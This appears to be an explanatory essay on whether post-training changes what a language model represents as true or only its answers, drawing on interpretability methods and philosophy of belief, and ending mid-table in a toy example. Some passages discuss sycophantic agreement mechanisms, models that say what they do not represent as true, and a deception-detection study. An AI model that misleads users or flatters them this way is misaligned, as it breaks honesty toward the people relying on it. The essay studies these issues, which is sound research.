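# Whether post-training changes a language model's beliefs or only its answers, and the cases in between

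## The two accounts and the tools used to test them

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous body of text, producing a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and answers questions. A model's answers to factual questions often change during post-training, and researchers disagree about whether this training alters what the model represents as true or only its answers.

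In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020, what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. It answered that you may develop arthritis, which is a common misconception. If a post-trained version of the same model answers that knuckle-cracking does not cause arthritis, something in the model has changed, but we can't tell what from the new answer alone.

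TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. Pretraining rewards a model for repeating these beliefs, since people often write them down. Lin and colleagues found that the largest models tended to be the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 replied that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest replied only that you smash a mirror.

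Post-training often raises scores on TruthfulQA. OpenAI found small but significant gains over GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and larger gains in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and most of the improvement came after training on human feedback, though OpenAI had not checked whether TruthfulQA questions had leaked into that training data. But in *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), accuracy on a multiple-choice version fell by 25% on average after post-training.

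The scores need some caution in any case. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that uses only six surface features of an answer, such as its length and the number of negations, and not the question. It identified the correct answers in the two-choice version with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that merely came to prefer negative phrasing would therefore score higher.

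### Two accounts of a changed answer

According to the wrapper account, post-training leaves the underlying computation unchanged and adds an output wrapper (a term from earlier studies of fine-tuning), a small learned change that turns the model's answer about arthritis into its denial. On the rewiring account, post-training changes what the model represents as true about knuckles and arthritis, or the mechanisms that produce that representation. The next section discusses when such a representation should be called a "belief".

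The wrapper account leaves open whether the base model represented the arthritis claim as true or false. The base model may have encoded the claim as false and produced it anyway, because text of that sort usually continues that way. A wrapper would then make the answer match the representation. If the base model had encoded the claim as true, the same wrapper would make the two differ.

A model's answers can change while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. Lin and colleagues tried several prompts on the largest GPT-3 and found that truthfulness varied considerably. With the best prompt, which encouraged truthful answers, 58% of answers were truthful, compared with 94% for a human participant. But only 21% were both true and informative, and that share barely changed across prompts. The benchmark counts "No comment" as truthful, so much of the gain came from noncommittal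 answers.

Which account is right affects how far users can trust what a model says. If a wrapper produced the correction, the misconception may still affect tasks other than answering the question directly, such as drafting advice for a patient, whereas a correction produced by rewiring should carry over to those tasks. The difference also matters if a developer trains a model to deny something true. An investigator could still find the truth in the model under a wrapper, but not after thorough rewiring. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, describes a model whose answers no longer reflect what it represents as one that "knows something but says something else", and considers this a central concern for judging honesty.

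### What each stage of training does

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces a reply by repeatedly predicting the next token from the tokens so far (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. It does this by minimising a loss, the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t in the training text. The loss does not depend on whether the text is true, so learning to predict a false sentence that people often write lowers it as well as learning to predict a true one does.

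Supervised fine-tuning normally keeps that objective but trains the model on example dialogues, adjusting the weights to make the example replies more probable. Preference training uses comparisons in which a person or another AI system picks the better of two replies to the same prompt. One common method, direct preference optimisation, raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. Another first trains a separate reward model to predict the choices, then uses its scores for reinforcement learning.

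In reinforcement learning the model writes its own replies, a reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point, so that training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the reply, r its score, π the model in training and π_ref a fixed copy from before this stage. KL measures how far the probabilities of the two have diverged, and β sets the price of divergence.

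The name of a post-training stage doesn't show whether it changes a model's knowledge or only its style. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes this argument about abilities. Training on good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning under a strong penalty may only amplify what the base model could already do. All these methods can adjust weights throughout the network, so it takes an examination of the model's internals to tell whether training changed the underlying computation or only added a thin layer on top of it.

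### Inside the model

Take the prompt "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. True or false?" The model splits it into tokens, each at its own position, and passes them through a stack of several dozen layers. At every position it keeps a running internal state, a long list of numbers known as the residual stream. Each layer reads this state and adds something to it:

new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

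The attention part brings in information only from earlier positions. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the state at the final position by an output matrix to get a score for every possible next token.

In this layout, the last word of the statement comes before the question, so anything the model works out about arthritis there can reach the answer only through later positions. The state at "arthritis" may therefore contain information that never reaches the position where the model answers "true" or "false".

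A feature is a property of the input that these internal states encode, often as a direction. The further the state lies along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. Attention is split among many parallel units called heads, and post-training can strengthen the influence a head already has. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on questions that come with a wrong answer stated as true. The base model already had the mechanism for going along with the wrong answer. The ten strongest heads in the later layers had nearly the same average effect before and after post-training (0.117 and 0.118), while the average effect of the ten strongest early heads more than doubled, from 0.051 to 0.116.

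### Probes, steering, patching and stitching

A truth probe is a simple classifier. Researchers run many statements of known truth value through the model, record the internal state h at one layer and position, and fit a direction w and an offset b so that w·h + b is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The direction w is called the truth direction. The probe's accuracy on new statements measures how well it can separate true from false using the internal state. A probe may detect something that only correlates with truth, such as the surface features of TruthfulQA answers, and even a perfect probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. To compare checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training), researchers either apply the base model's probe unchanged to the post-trained model (a frozen probe) or train a new probe on the post-trained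 model (a refitted probe). A frozen probe that still works indicates that the old direction still separates true statements from false ones. If only the refitted probe works, the information is still present but is encoded differently.

Steering tests whether a model uses a direction that a probe has found. Researchers add a multiple of the direction to the model's internal state as it runs and measure how the answer changes. If the model uses its truth direction in the expected way, a push towards "true" should make it more likely to call the arthritis claim true. If the answer does not change, or moves the wrong way, the probe can detect the direction, but the direction does not drive the answer as expected.

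Activation patching replaces a model's internal states at chosen layers and positions with those from another run or another model. A researcher might give the arthritis prompt to both checkpoints and copy the base model's states at the question positions into the post-trained model. If the post-trained model then gives the old answer, those states carried the information that made the two models' answers differ. The test is valid only if the two models encode information similarly enough, which is plausible when one was trained from the other.

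Stitching combines the weights of two checkpoints, taking the lower layers from one and the upper layers from the other, and tests which answer the hybrid gives. If post-training only added a wrapper in the last layers, a hybrid with base-model lower layers and post-trained upper layers should give the new answer. According to Laubrock, stitching identifies the layers where a change occurs, while patching between checkpoints identifies the positions in the prompt.

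### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known claim close to the wrapper account is the superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, their word for post-training, teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough for post-training. Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a base model of 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts and replies. In a blind comparison, human raters judged its replies equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The raters compared whole replies, though, so the result concerns helpfulness far more than any particular fact.

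In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a post-trained model write a reply and checked which token the base model would have chosen at each position. The base model's first choice was the same token at 77.7% of positions, and the largest shifts were mostly in stylistic words such as "Thank" and "However". This is weaker support for the hypothesis than it seems when the subject is truth, because a single shifted token can turn "may" into "does not". The base model was also continuing a reply that the post-trained model had begun. Once that reply contains the words "There is no evidence that", a base model can finish the sentence correctly even if it would have written something false on its own.

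Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested the wrapper account more literally in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They froze all the layers of a base model and trained only a correction to its output matrix, so that its next-token probabilities imitated those of the post-trained version. For the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative rose from 34% to 66%, close to the full chat model's 68%. For the 13-billion-weight version, it rose from 23% to 55%, compared with the chat model's 71%. A change at the last step can therefore produce much of the gain, at least on this benchmark, but this doesn't show that ordinary post-training works that way. The correction was also trained on 717 other questions from the same benchmark, whose answers share a recognisable style, and learning that style may have contributed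 to the gain.

Critics of the hypothesis have mostly challenged its claim about capabilities. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that formatting mistakes largely disappear after about 100 examples, while reasoning keeps improving with thousands. A model they trained on the 1,000 LIMA examples solved 14.7% of a set of school mathematics problems, while one trained on 1,000 mathematics examples solved 46.5%. A GPT-4o judge still preferred the first model's answers 84.4% of the time. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". The researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, rejects it outright but still sees post-training as a way to draw out what is already in a base model.

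Part of this dispute is about words. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, complain that nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats", so that supporters and critics could each pick a convenient meaning. Their replacement is a length. Let T be a task, δ a target score and θ the weights of a model. The complexity of the task given the model is

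C(T_δ | θ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that, with access to θ, scores at least δ on T

The hypothesis then says that a pretrained model reduces the program needed for many tasks from very long to short. No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program, so the researchers built actual programs and used their sizes as upper bounds on that length. Some programs contained a compressed prompt, others a few training examples with code to train on them, and others a small set of extra weights. One program of 4,358 bits, roughly 545 bytes, brought a pretrained model with 32 billion weights to 72.2% on school mathematics. Without such programs, the pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%.

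Their comparison of checkpoints shows that pretraining made strong performance reachable and that post-training mainly shortened the program needed to reach it. Pretraining raised the best mathematics score of the 7-billion-weight Olmo3 from 1.1% with random weights to 67.6%, but reaching that score took a program of about 5 million bits. For SmolLM3, a smaller model, scores levelled off only at a program length of around 6 gigabytes. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score, from 58.4% to 82.8%. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits scored hardly any better. Developers had included training data for these tasks in the post-training of both models, which may explain part of the reduction in program length.

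The new definition makes the hypothesis testable, but it doesn't measure how deep a change goes. A short program can contain a few examples and retrain every layer on them. The resulting change is superficial under the definition because the program takes few bits, but it could still change what the model represents about arthritis. Chen and colleagues had tied superficiality to the output layer, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to do so. Even if the 2026 version of the hypothesis is correct, whether post-training changes beliefs or only answers therefore remains open.

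### Between wrapper and rewiring

The knuckle answer could also have changed in ways that fit neither account well. Post-training may have reweighted existing features without adding or removing any, for instance by strengthening one that marks a claim as folklore. It may have changed the persona, the speaker whose views the model reproduces, so that the model now answers as a careful assistant rather than as a typical writer on the web. Or it may have changed the readout, so that the position producing the answer now draws on a representation of the claim as false that the base model already had but did not use.

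## What would count as a changed belief

Researchers could make every measurement on the knuckle question, including which layers post-training altered, which features grew stronger and how the model now answers. They could still disagree about whether the model used to believe that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis and has stopped believing it, because philosophers don't agree on what a belief is.

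Researchers agree that a belief is an attitude to a proposition (a claim that can be true or false). Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, counts desire and subjective probability as attitudes of the same family. Containing information is not enough for belief. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of tracks in the snow, from which we can learn about the local wildlife even though the snow doesn't know anything about it. Researchers disagree about what else belief requires.

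### Four accounts of belief

On a representational account, a belief is an inner state that stores a claim and that the system uses as true. Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of this view, described these states as sentences in a "language of thought". For the knuckle question, a researcher would look for the state that represents "knuckle-cracking causes arthritis" and check whether post-training changed it. If the base model already represented the claim as false, that representation was a belief only if the model used it for something.

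Eric Schwitzgebel defends a dispositional account of belief. On this account, people believe something if they mostly respond in the ways associated with believing it, including what they say when asked, what they do, what they infer and what surprises them. Nobody fits such a pattern perfectly, and some people fit only half of it. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, Ben reads that the bridge on his way to work will be closed and immediately realizes he needs another route, but the next morning he drives towards the bridge anyway. Schwitzgebel calls this in-between belief and thinks no hidden fact would settle whether Ben "really" believes the bridge is closed. A post-trained model that denies the arthritis claim when asked, but warns a pianist about it in a letter, would be in much the same position.

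For language models, researchers often reduce the dispositional account to answers to direct questions. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) follow Schwitzgebel in requiring that a model consistently assert a claim when asked about it to count as believing it. They gave models sets of three statements, such as "Birds have wings", "A blackbird is a bird" and "Blackbirds have wings", and counted how often a model that accepted the first two also accepted the third. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model and its instruction-tuned version scored the same on accuracy and on coherence. This doesn't show that the two versions have the same beliefs, since they could have made their mistakes on different questions. Ward and colleagues also concede that question-answering gives only a limited view of a model's beliefs.

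Interpretationism, which Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson developed, holds that a system has whatever beliefs and desires figure in the best interpretation of its behaviour. Someone takes what Dennett calls the intentional stance when they predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win and sees the threat to its queen. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne presents the idea as a bold conjecture that there is no gap between our best judgements of what someone believes and what they actually believe. On this view, a belief may correspond to an inner state, but it doesn't have to.

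To infer a base model's beliefs from what it writes, an interpreter needs some idea of its goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes belief, desire and action as a triad in which knowing any two lets you predict the third. An interpreter can guess what an animal wants, and so work out what it believes from what it does. Nobody knows what a base model wants, if it wants anything, so it could write "arthritis" because it aims at truth and is mistaken, or because it aims at typical text and is right about what is typical. An assistant is easier to interpret, because you can predict much of what it writes by assuming it tries to answer correctly. An interpretationist could therefore conclude that post-training gave the system its first belief about knuckles rather than replacing an earlier one.

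Hofweber and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different premise, that a false belief is defective because it is false, whereas imagining something false is not defective. The internal states of a base model function to help predict text, and a state that does this well is not defective even if what it represents is false. So these states are not beliefs, even if they make up a detailed model of the world. Training that rewards truthful answers can give the same states a new function, and they can then become beliefs. If this is right, post-training could create a belief about arthritis without changing what the model represents about arthritis.

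On a fragmented account, a single believer can have several stores of information that guide different tasks. David Lewis recalled once thinking that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He didn't notice the contradiction because he never used all three beliefs at once. Robert Stalnaker similarly allowed that one person could have several belief states, each active in its own kind of situation. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo go further and describe what someone knows relative to a purpose. For example, most English speakers can confirm at once that "dreamt" ends in "mt", but many can't think of it when asked for a word with that ending.

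This suits language models rather well. A model might be able to use the information that knuckle-cracking is harmless when it judges a written statement but not when it continues a conversation. A change of readout would then make the same information available for conversation too. Whether the model believed the claim before training would depend on the task, just as it depends on the task whether English speakers know a word ending in "mt".

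These accounts can be combined. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act before deciding whether it has beliefs.

### Four requirements for a belief in a language model

Researchers who work with probes need a more exact standard than "an inner state used as true". In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose that an internal representation should meet four requirements, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what someone believes, such as offering bets, don't work on a system that can't receive a payout.

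A representation is accurate if what a probe decodes from it is mostly correct on claims the model ought to know. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well, and a representation that is wrong about everything could not do that. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, where many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained on statements without negations. The probes scored over 80% on common facts but only between 40% and 60% when "not" was added to the statements, so they had been detecting something other than truth.

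The knuckle question adds a difficulty because the belief a researcher suspects in the base model is false. If a probe classifies the arthritis claim as true, the model may hold a false belief or the probe may be wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein would therefore first establish that a probe is accurate on claims where the model should be right, then use it to look for systematic mistakes.

Coherence requires that the decoded beliefs fit together. If the representation gives degrees of belief, they should roughly obey the laws of probability, for example

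P(A) + P(not A) = 1 and P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

They should also hold when sentences are rephrased, and the method should work on combinations of sentences as well as single ones. Researchers can check all this without knowing which claims are true, which helps on disputed subjects. But a model's record of what most Westerners believe could be nearly as coherent as its record of what is true. The record of Westerners' beliefs would put the arthritis claim on the "true" side and its negation on the "false" side, so it would pass a coherence test.

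A representation is uniform if the same decoding scheme works across subjects, so that a direction found with statements about cities also separates true statements from false ones about joints. If true statements lay toward one end of the direction for cities and toward the opposite end for joints, that would count as two schemes. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against uniformity: Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the truth direction can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement exists partly for the researcher's convenience. A model that tracked truth differently for different subjects would still have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them, which is close to the fragmented account. Uniformity would not be enough by itself, since a feature that marks a sentence as familiar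 could work equally well on every subject.

The use criterion requires the model to draw on the representation, as a person draws on a belief, when it works out what to write. Suppose a model has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If it switches from the umbrella to the newspaper when researchers push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", that is evidence of use. Such tests are limited because nobody fully understands how the model turns beliefs into text. A model that aims to mislead people would also do better with true beliefs, but it would use them to write different things than an honest model would. And a direction in the model's internal state that only controls whether the next word is "true" or "false" would change its answer to a question about arthritis without being a belief.

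Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to say how a model's beliefs should cohere while training changes its weights. Their requirements therefore apply to each checkpoint separately, and a researcher has to compare the results. For example, both checkpoints might have an accurate, coherent and uniform representation of the arthritis claim as false, but only the post-trained model might use it. By these standards, the base model did not believe that the claim is false, and post-training produced that belief by making the model use a representation it already had.

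### The network or the character

A base model will continue a physician's lecture as readily as a folk healer's pamphlet, and the two will disagree about whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Murray Shanahan, who popularized the role-play view of chatbots, treats the network as a simulator and the speakers it produces as simulacra. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) describes the simulator as generating a set of these characters "in superposition", meaning that several remain possible at once. On this view, the base model's answer about arthritis belonged to whatever writer the prompt suggested. After post-training, the default speaker is an assistant, and its denial that knuckle cracking causes arthritis shows what the model treats as true while speaking as that assistant (a persona-conditional belief). The denial doesn't establish that the network's own beliefs changed,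 or that it had any.

Simple chatbots can't check what they say against the world, which *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* gives as another reason to be wary of saying they have beliefs. Talk of belief can be taken more literally for systems that can look things up. Many assistants now search the web and run code, so the caution has less force than it had in 2024, but it still applies to a model that answers the knuckle question from its weights alone.

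Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the question of real belief by introducing quasi-beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour can be interpreted, on a suitable scheme, as that of something that believes p. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for the new term. Quasi-beliefs are easy to have, as Chalmers says, and a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has some.

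Chalmers attributes beliefs to the thread, a chain of processing steps in which each step receives the conversation so far from the previous one. He rejects the model itself as the believer because it is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently across conversations to have one coherent set of beliefs. He also rejects the hardware, since one conversation may pass through several data centres.

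Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, accept most of this but disagree about conversations in which the model is switched partway through. As a model reads a conversation, it stores internal vectors for every token, which its attention heads use later. A different model can't use these vectors and has to build its own from the transcript. Suppose an older checkpoint tells a user that cracking knuckles causes arthritis, and the conversation is then switched to a newer checkpoint that denies it. Chalmers would say that one interlocutor has changed its quasi-belief, while Beckmann and Butlin would say that a second mind has replaced the first and neither has changed its belief. By the same reasoning, a base model and the assistant trained from it would be two subjects with different beliefs.

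They also think that characters may be better candidates than Chalmers allows, because a character such as the helpful assistant has fairly stable views across many conversations. One of their proposals ties the mind to a persona within a single conversation, and another ties it to a persona wherever the model adopts it. The network might form one judgement about arthritis, which each persona then expresses or hides, or it might represent the same claim as true for one persona and false for another. Experiments that change the speaker can help distinguish these possibilities.

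Chalmers has also argued that Claude, Anthropic's model, does not role-play the assistant but "realizes" it. Jack Lindsey, who studies model internals at Anthropic, replied with a transcript in which the model writes John F. Kennedy's lines, and asked whether it realizes Kennedy too. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* reports the exchange and argues for Chalmers's conclusion on different grounds. A model that takes itself for an AI assistant will meet users and a working Python interpreter, as it expects, while one that takes itself for Kennedy will soon meet things that make no sense in 1962. This is a good reason to treat the assistant's beliefs about itself as special, but not its beliefs about joints, because a simulated Kennedy can be as right or as wrong about those as the assistant.

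Describing a model as role-playing doesn't settle much unless one specifies which role-play view one means. Berger and Dung (*Mask or Mind?*, 2026) found that researchers apply many different role-play views inconsistently. They also found that it is often unclear what these views predict, or how a test could distinguish them from views on which the model has its own mental states.

### When a prompt changes the belief

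Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, doubts that a model's apparent beliefs are psychological states at all if a single instruction to play a villain can reverse them, and suggests "hyper-contextual prediction" instead. Chalmers thinks a core of consistent behaviour is enough for a psychological state. The knuckle question is a reasonable test of this disagreement, because a belief that changes only when someone asks for a villain is more stable than one that changes whenever the question is reworded.

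Smith and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same instability. Researchers often test for deception by establishing what a model believes in one setting, putting it in another, and counting it as lying if it contradicts itself. This assumes that the model's belief stayed the same in the new setting. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini, in a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. Gemini continued to say so under ordinary questioning, and stopped only when given convincing contrary evidence or prompts close to jailbreaks. In contrast, models given elaborate fictional roles almost always went back to their real identity after being told "You can stop roleplaying now".

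Smith and colleagues considered whether Gemini was only following an instruction to play a role, and found that neither "Pretend you are Qwen" nor far-fetched characters had the same effect as the plain prompt. They conclude that the plain prompt probably changed what the model believed about itself, so that "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake. That seems plausible for identity, because a system prompt is normally good evidence about it. A model has no such reason to defer to a prompt about arthritis, on which it has read thousands of pages, and the experiment doesn't show that a prompt could change that belief as easily. The warning about contradictions still applies, though. If a post-trained model denies the arthritis claim as an assistant and affirms it under a prompt that makes it a folk healer, the contradiction alone doesn't show that either answer is a lie.

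In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the internal representations of Google's Gemma 3 that separated correct from incorrect answers to basic science questions. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. The incorrect answers moved to the "factual" side, which suggests that the direction had tracked the expected answer rather than the truth. To separate the two, they fitted a new direction with opposite-day examples in the training data.

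The improved direction still flipped in longer conversations. Lampinen and colleagues replayed one conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness and another in which it ends up describing itself as a god. By the end, the model represented false answers to questions on those topics as more factual than true ones. Its representations of general science questions stayed roughly the same. The effect occurred whether or not the model had written the conversation, but it was much weaker when the context was a story clearly presented as science fiction.

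This complicates a simple representational account. If the direction stores what the model takes to be true, a script written by another system can reverse some of the model's beliefs within a few turns. If it stores something else, such as what is true according to the current speaker, a probe that passes the usual tests may not have found the model's beliefs. Lampinen and colleagues think their results fit a model that takes on a role, which is compatible with both readings. Researchers who compare two checkpoints therefore have to use the same conversation for both, or they may mistake an effect of context for an effect of training.

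### One change and several verdicts

An imaginary case shows how far the accounts can diverge. A developer fine-tunes a model on a few hundred true-or-false quiz items about medical myths, including the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The model called this claim true in 90 of 100 phrasings before training and in 5 afterwards. The developer also asks it for 100 letters to a pianist who cracks her knuckles. In 80 of them it tells her to stop or risk arthritis, as it did before training. A frozen truth probe classifies the claim as true in both versions of the model. When researchers steer that internal state towards "false", the warning disappears from the letters, but the quiz answers stay the same.

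| Account | Has the model's belief changed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | No | The state that stores the claim is unchanged and still guides the advice |
| Dispositional, direct questions only | Yes | The model now consistently denies the claim when asked |
| Dispositional, all responses | Partly | It denies the claim but advises people as if it were true |
| Interpretationist | Probably not | "Still believes it, and has learnt the expected quiz answer" predicts the most behaviour |
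| Fragmented | For one task | The quiz draws on new information and the letters on old |

Hofweber and colleagues propose measuring the strength of a model's belief by its next-token probabilities. Training has lowered the probability of "true" in the quiz, so by that measure the belief has weakened. An output wrapper that changed the answer would also change the belief by that measure, and the distinction between changing a belief and changing only an answer would largely disappear.

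### Whether the dispute is only verbal

The rows of the table arguably contain no disagreement about the model. Everyone accepts that it gives the new answer in the quiz and the old advice in the letters, and they differ only over which pattern to call "belief". Curry (2021) gives this view some support from the human case, arguing in *How Beliefs are like Colors* that people can have the beliefs we attribute to them in everyday life without having the inner states that some cognitive scientists call beliefs, and can have those states without the beliefs. If so, "belief" refers to two different things, and an interpretationist and a representationalist may each be right about one of them.

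Some of the dispute is about how to use the word "belief". We have to decide whether it applies to a system that shows only half the usual pattern of responses, and whether it applies to one without conscious experience. Schwitzgebel sidesteps the second question with the term "belief*", which covers behaviour and thinking but not experience. There may also be no fact about the exact content of a belief. In an example from Smith and colleagues, someone who has left a keycard at home need not believe anything definite about whether it is in the bedroom or in a coat pocket. Similarly, a model that warns the pianist may have no settled state that distinguishes "causes arthritis" from "is bad for your joints".

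But the accounts also lead people to expect different results, which experiments can check. Someone who hears that the model no longer believes the claim will expect the letters to change, and in the imaginary case they don't. Tests of belief depth measure how far such a correction spreads. Experiments can also test whether one internal state guides both the quiz answers and the letters. If one did, steering it would have changed both, so the steering result in the example is evidence for separate stores, whatever we call them. A developer who wanted to correct the letters would need to know this.

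The same goes for honesty. Lying means asserting what one believes to be false, so whether the quiz answer is a lie depends partly on how one uses the word "believe". But that choice of usage doesn't affect whether the model will warn a real pianist about arthritis after denying the link in a test.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a state can become a belief because training selected it for its contribution to truthful answers. Two networks with identical weights could then have different beliefs, if one came out of such training and the other came about by accident. No probe, patch or steering experiment could tell them apart, and neither could a comparison of their answers.

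## A worked example: five different changes that give the same answer

The toy model below shows why a changed answer gives little information about what training did. Its numbers are invented, and it doesn't describe any real network. It estimates whether a claim is true from only two features: how well the evidence supports the claim, and how often people assert it.

### The toy model

If the model answers "true" with probability p, the log-odds of that answer are L = ln(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds of 0 mean 50%, and positive values mean that the model leans towards "true". In the toy model,

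L = g_t r_t x_t + g_p r_p x_p + b

Here x_t is the evidence that the claim is true, which is negative if the evidence is against the claim, and x_p is the claim's popularity, which is negative if people rarely make it. Each g is how strongly earlier layers write a feature into the model's internal state, and each r is how strongly the answer reads it. The constant b is the same for every claim.

In the base model g_t = g_p = 1, r_t = 1, r_p = 2 and b = 0, so popularity counts twice as much as truth. This crudely represents a model that has learnt to continue text as people usually write it. The arthritis claim, a popular misconception, has x_t = −1 and x_p = +1. Its log-odds are −1 + 2 = +1, so the model calls the claim true 73% of the time, even though the model's own evidence is against it.

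The sum in this equation has a counterpart in real models. *MetaSteer* (2026) shows that the difference between the log-probabilities of any two next tokens is a linear function of the model's final internal state. But a real model reaches that state through dozens of nonlinear layers and many features, so the toy model is realistic only for the last step.

### Five routes from 73% to 27%

Suppose that after post-training the model calls the arthritis claim true only 27% of the time, which means L = −1. Any of these four changes would do it:

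- An output wrapper lowers b from 0 to −2, so L = −1 + 2 − 2 = −1.
- Reweighting lowers g_p from 1 to 0. The model stops writing the popularity feature, and L = −1 + 0 = −1.
- A change of readout lowers r_p from 2 to 0. The model still writes the popularity feature, but the answer ignores it, and again L = −1 + 0 = −1.
- A changed belief lowers x_t from −1 to −3 for this claim alone, so L = −3 + 2 = −1.

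The fifth change needs a different equation, because it concerns who is speaking. Suppose the model sometimes answers as a typical writer, who calls the arthritis claim true 90% of the time, and sometimes as a medical expert, who does so 10% of the time. If w is the writer's share, then

P("true") = 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w)

The model answers "true" 73% of the time when one persona's share is 79%, and 27% when that share is 21%. In this case, post-training has changed which persona the model usually adopts, but not each persona's view of knuckles.

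In this example, the base model had weak evidence against the claim, and the change in belief only strengthened it. A truth probe would classify the claim as false before and after the change, which would show only in the probe's score. If the base model had instead represented the claim as true, with x_t = +1, it would have started at L = +3, or 95% "true". The same wrapper would then have lowered L to +1, and the model would still have called the claim true.

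### Telling the five apart

Other questions can distinguish some of these changes. Take an obscure truth, a well-supported claim that few people make, with x_t = +1 and x_p = −1. It starts at 1 − 2 = −1, so the base model usually calls it false. The wrapper lowers it to −3, so the model calls it true only 5% of the time. Reweighting and the new readout both raise it to +1. The changed belief affects only the arthritis claim, so the obscure truth stays at −1. If the writer calls the obscure truth true 10% of the time and the expert does so 90% of the time, the change of persona also raises it to +1.

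We next ask a question whose answer depends on whether the arthritis claim is true, such as whether a pianist should stop cracking her knuckles. We set the log-odds of "yes" to x_t + 2, where the 2 represents general caution. The base model's log-odds are +1, so it advises her to stop 73% of the time. Of the five changes, only the change in belief alters these log-odds, lowering them to −1.

Reweighting and the new readout are harder to separate because g_p and r_p enter the equation only as a product. No true-or-false question of this kind can show which of them fell to zero, whatever the claim, so we need a different question whose answer depends on the same feature. Suppose the model answers "Do many people believe this?" with log-odds of 2g_p x_p. For the arthritis claim, this starts at +2, or 88% "yes". It falls to 0 under reweighting, because the model no longer writes the feature,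 but stays at +2 under the new readout, because only the true-or-false answer ignores popularity.

Activation patching can also separate these changes. Just before the readout, we replace the trained model's written features with the base model's, g_t x_t and g_p x_p. This brings back the old answer if training changed those features, as in reweighting and changed belief. It has no effect if training added a wrapper or a new readout, because those act later.

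To test for a change of persona, the researcher gives both models a prompt that fixes the speaker, such as the author of a rheumatology textbook. If post-training changed only the persona, both models should then call the arthritis claim true about 10% of the time. A prompt rarely fixes the persona completely, but the results should still be close. If the prompt makes the expert 100 times more likely relative to the writer, the base model says "true" 12.9% of the time and the post-trained model 10.2%. A wrapper would leave a larger gap, because subtracting 2 from the expert's log-odds lowers 10% to 1.5%.

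| Test (log-odds) | Base model | Wrapper | Reweighting | Readout | Changed belief | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconception | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Obscure truth | −1 | −3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
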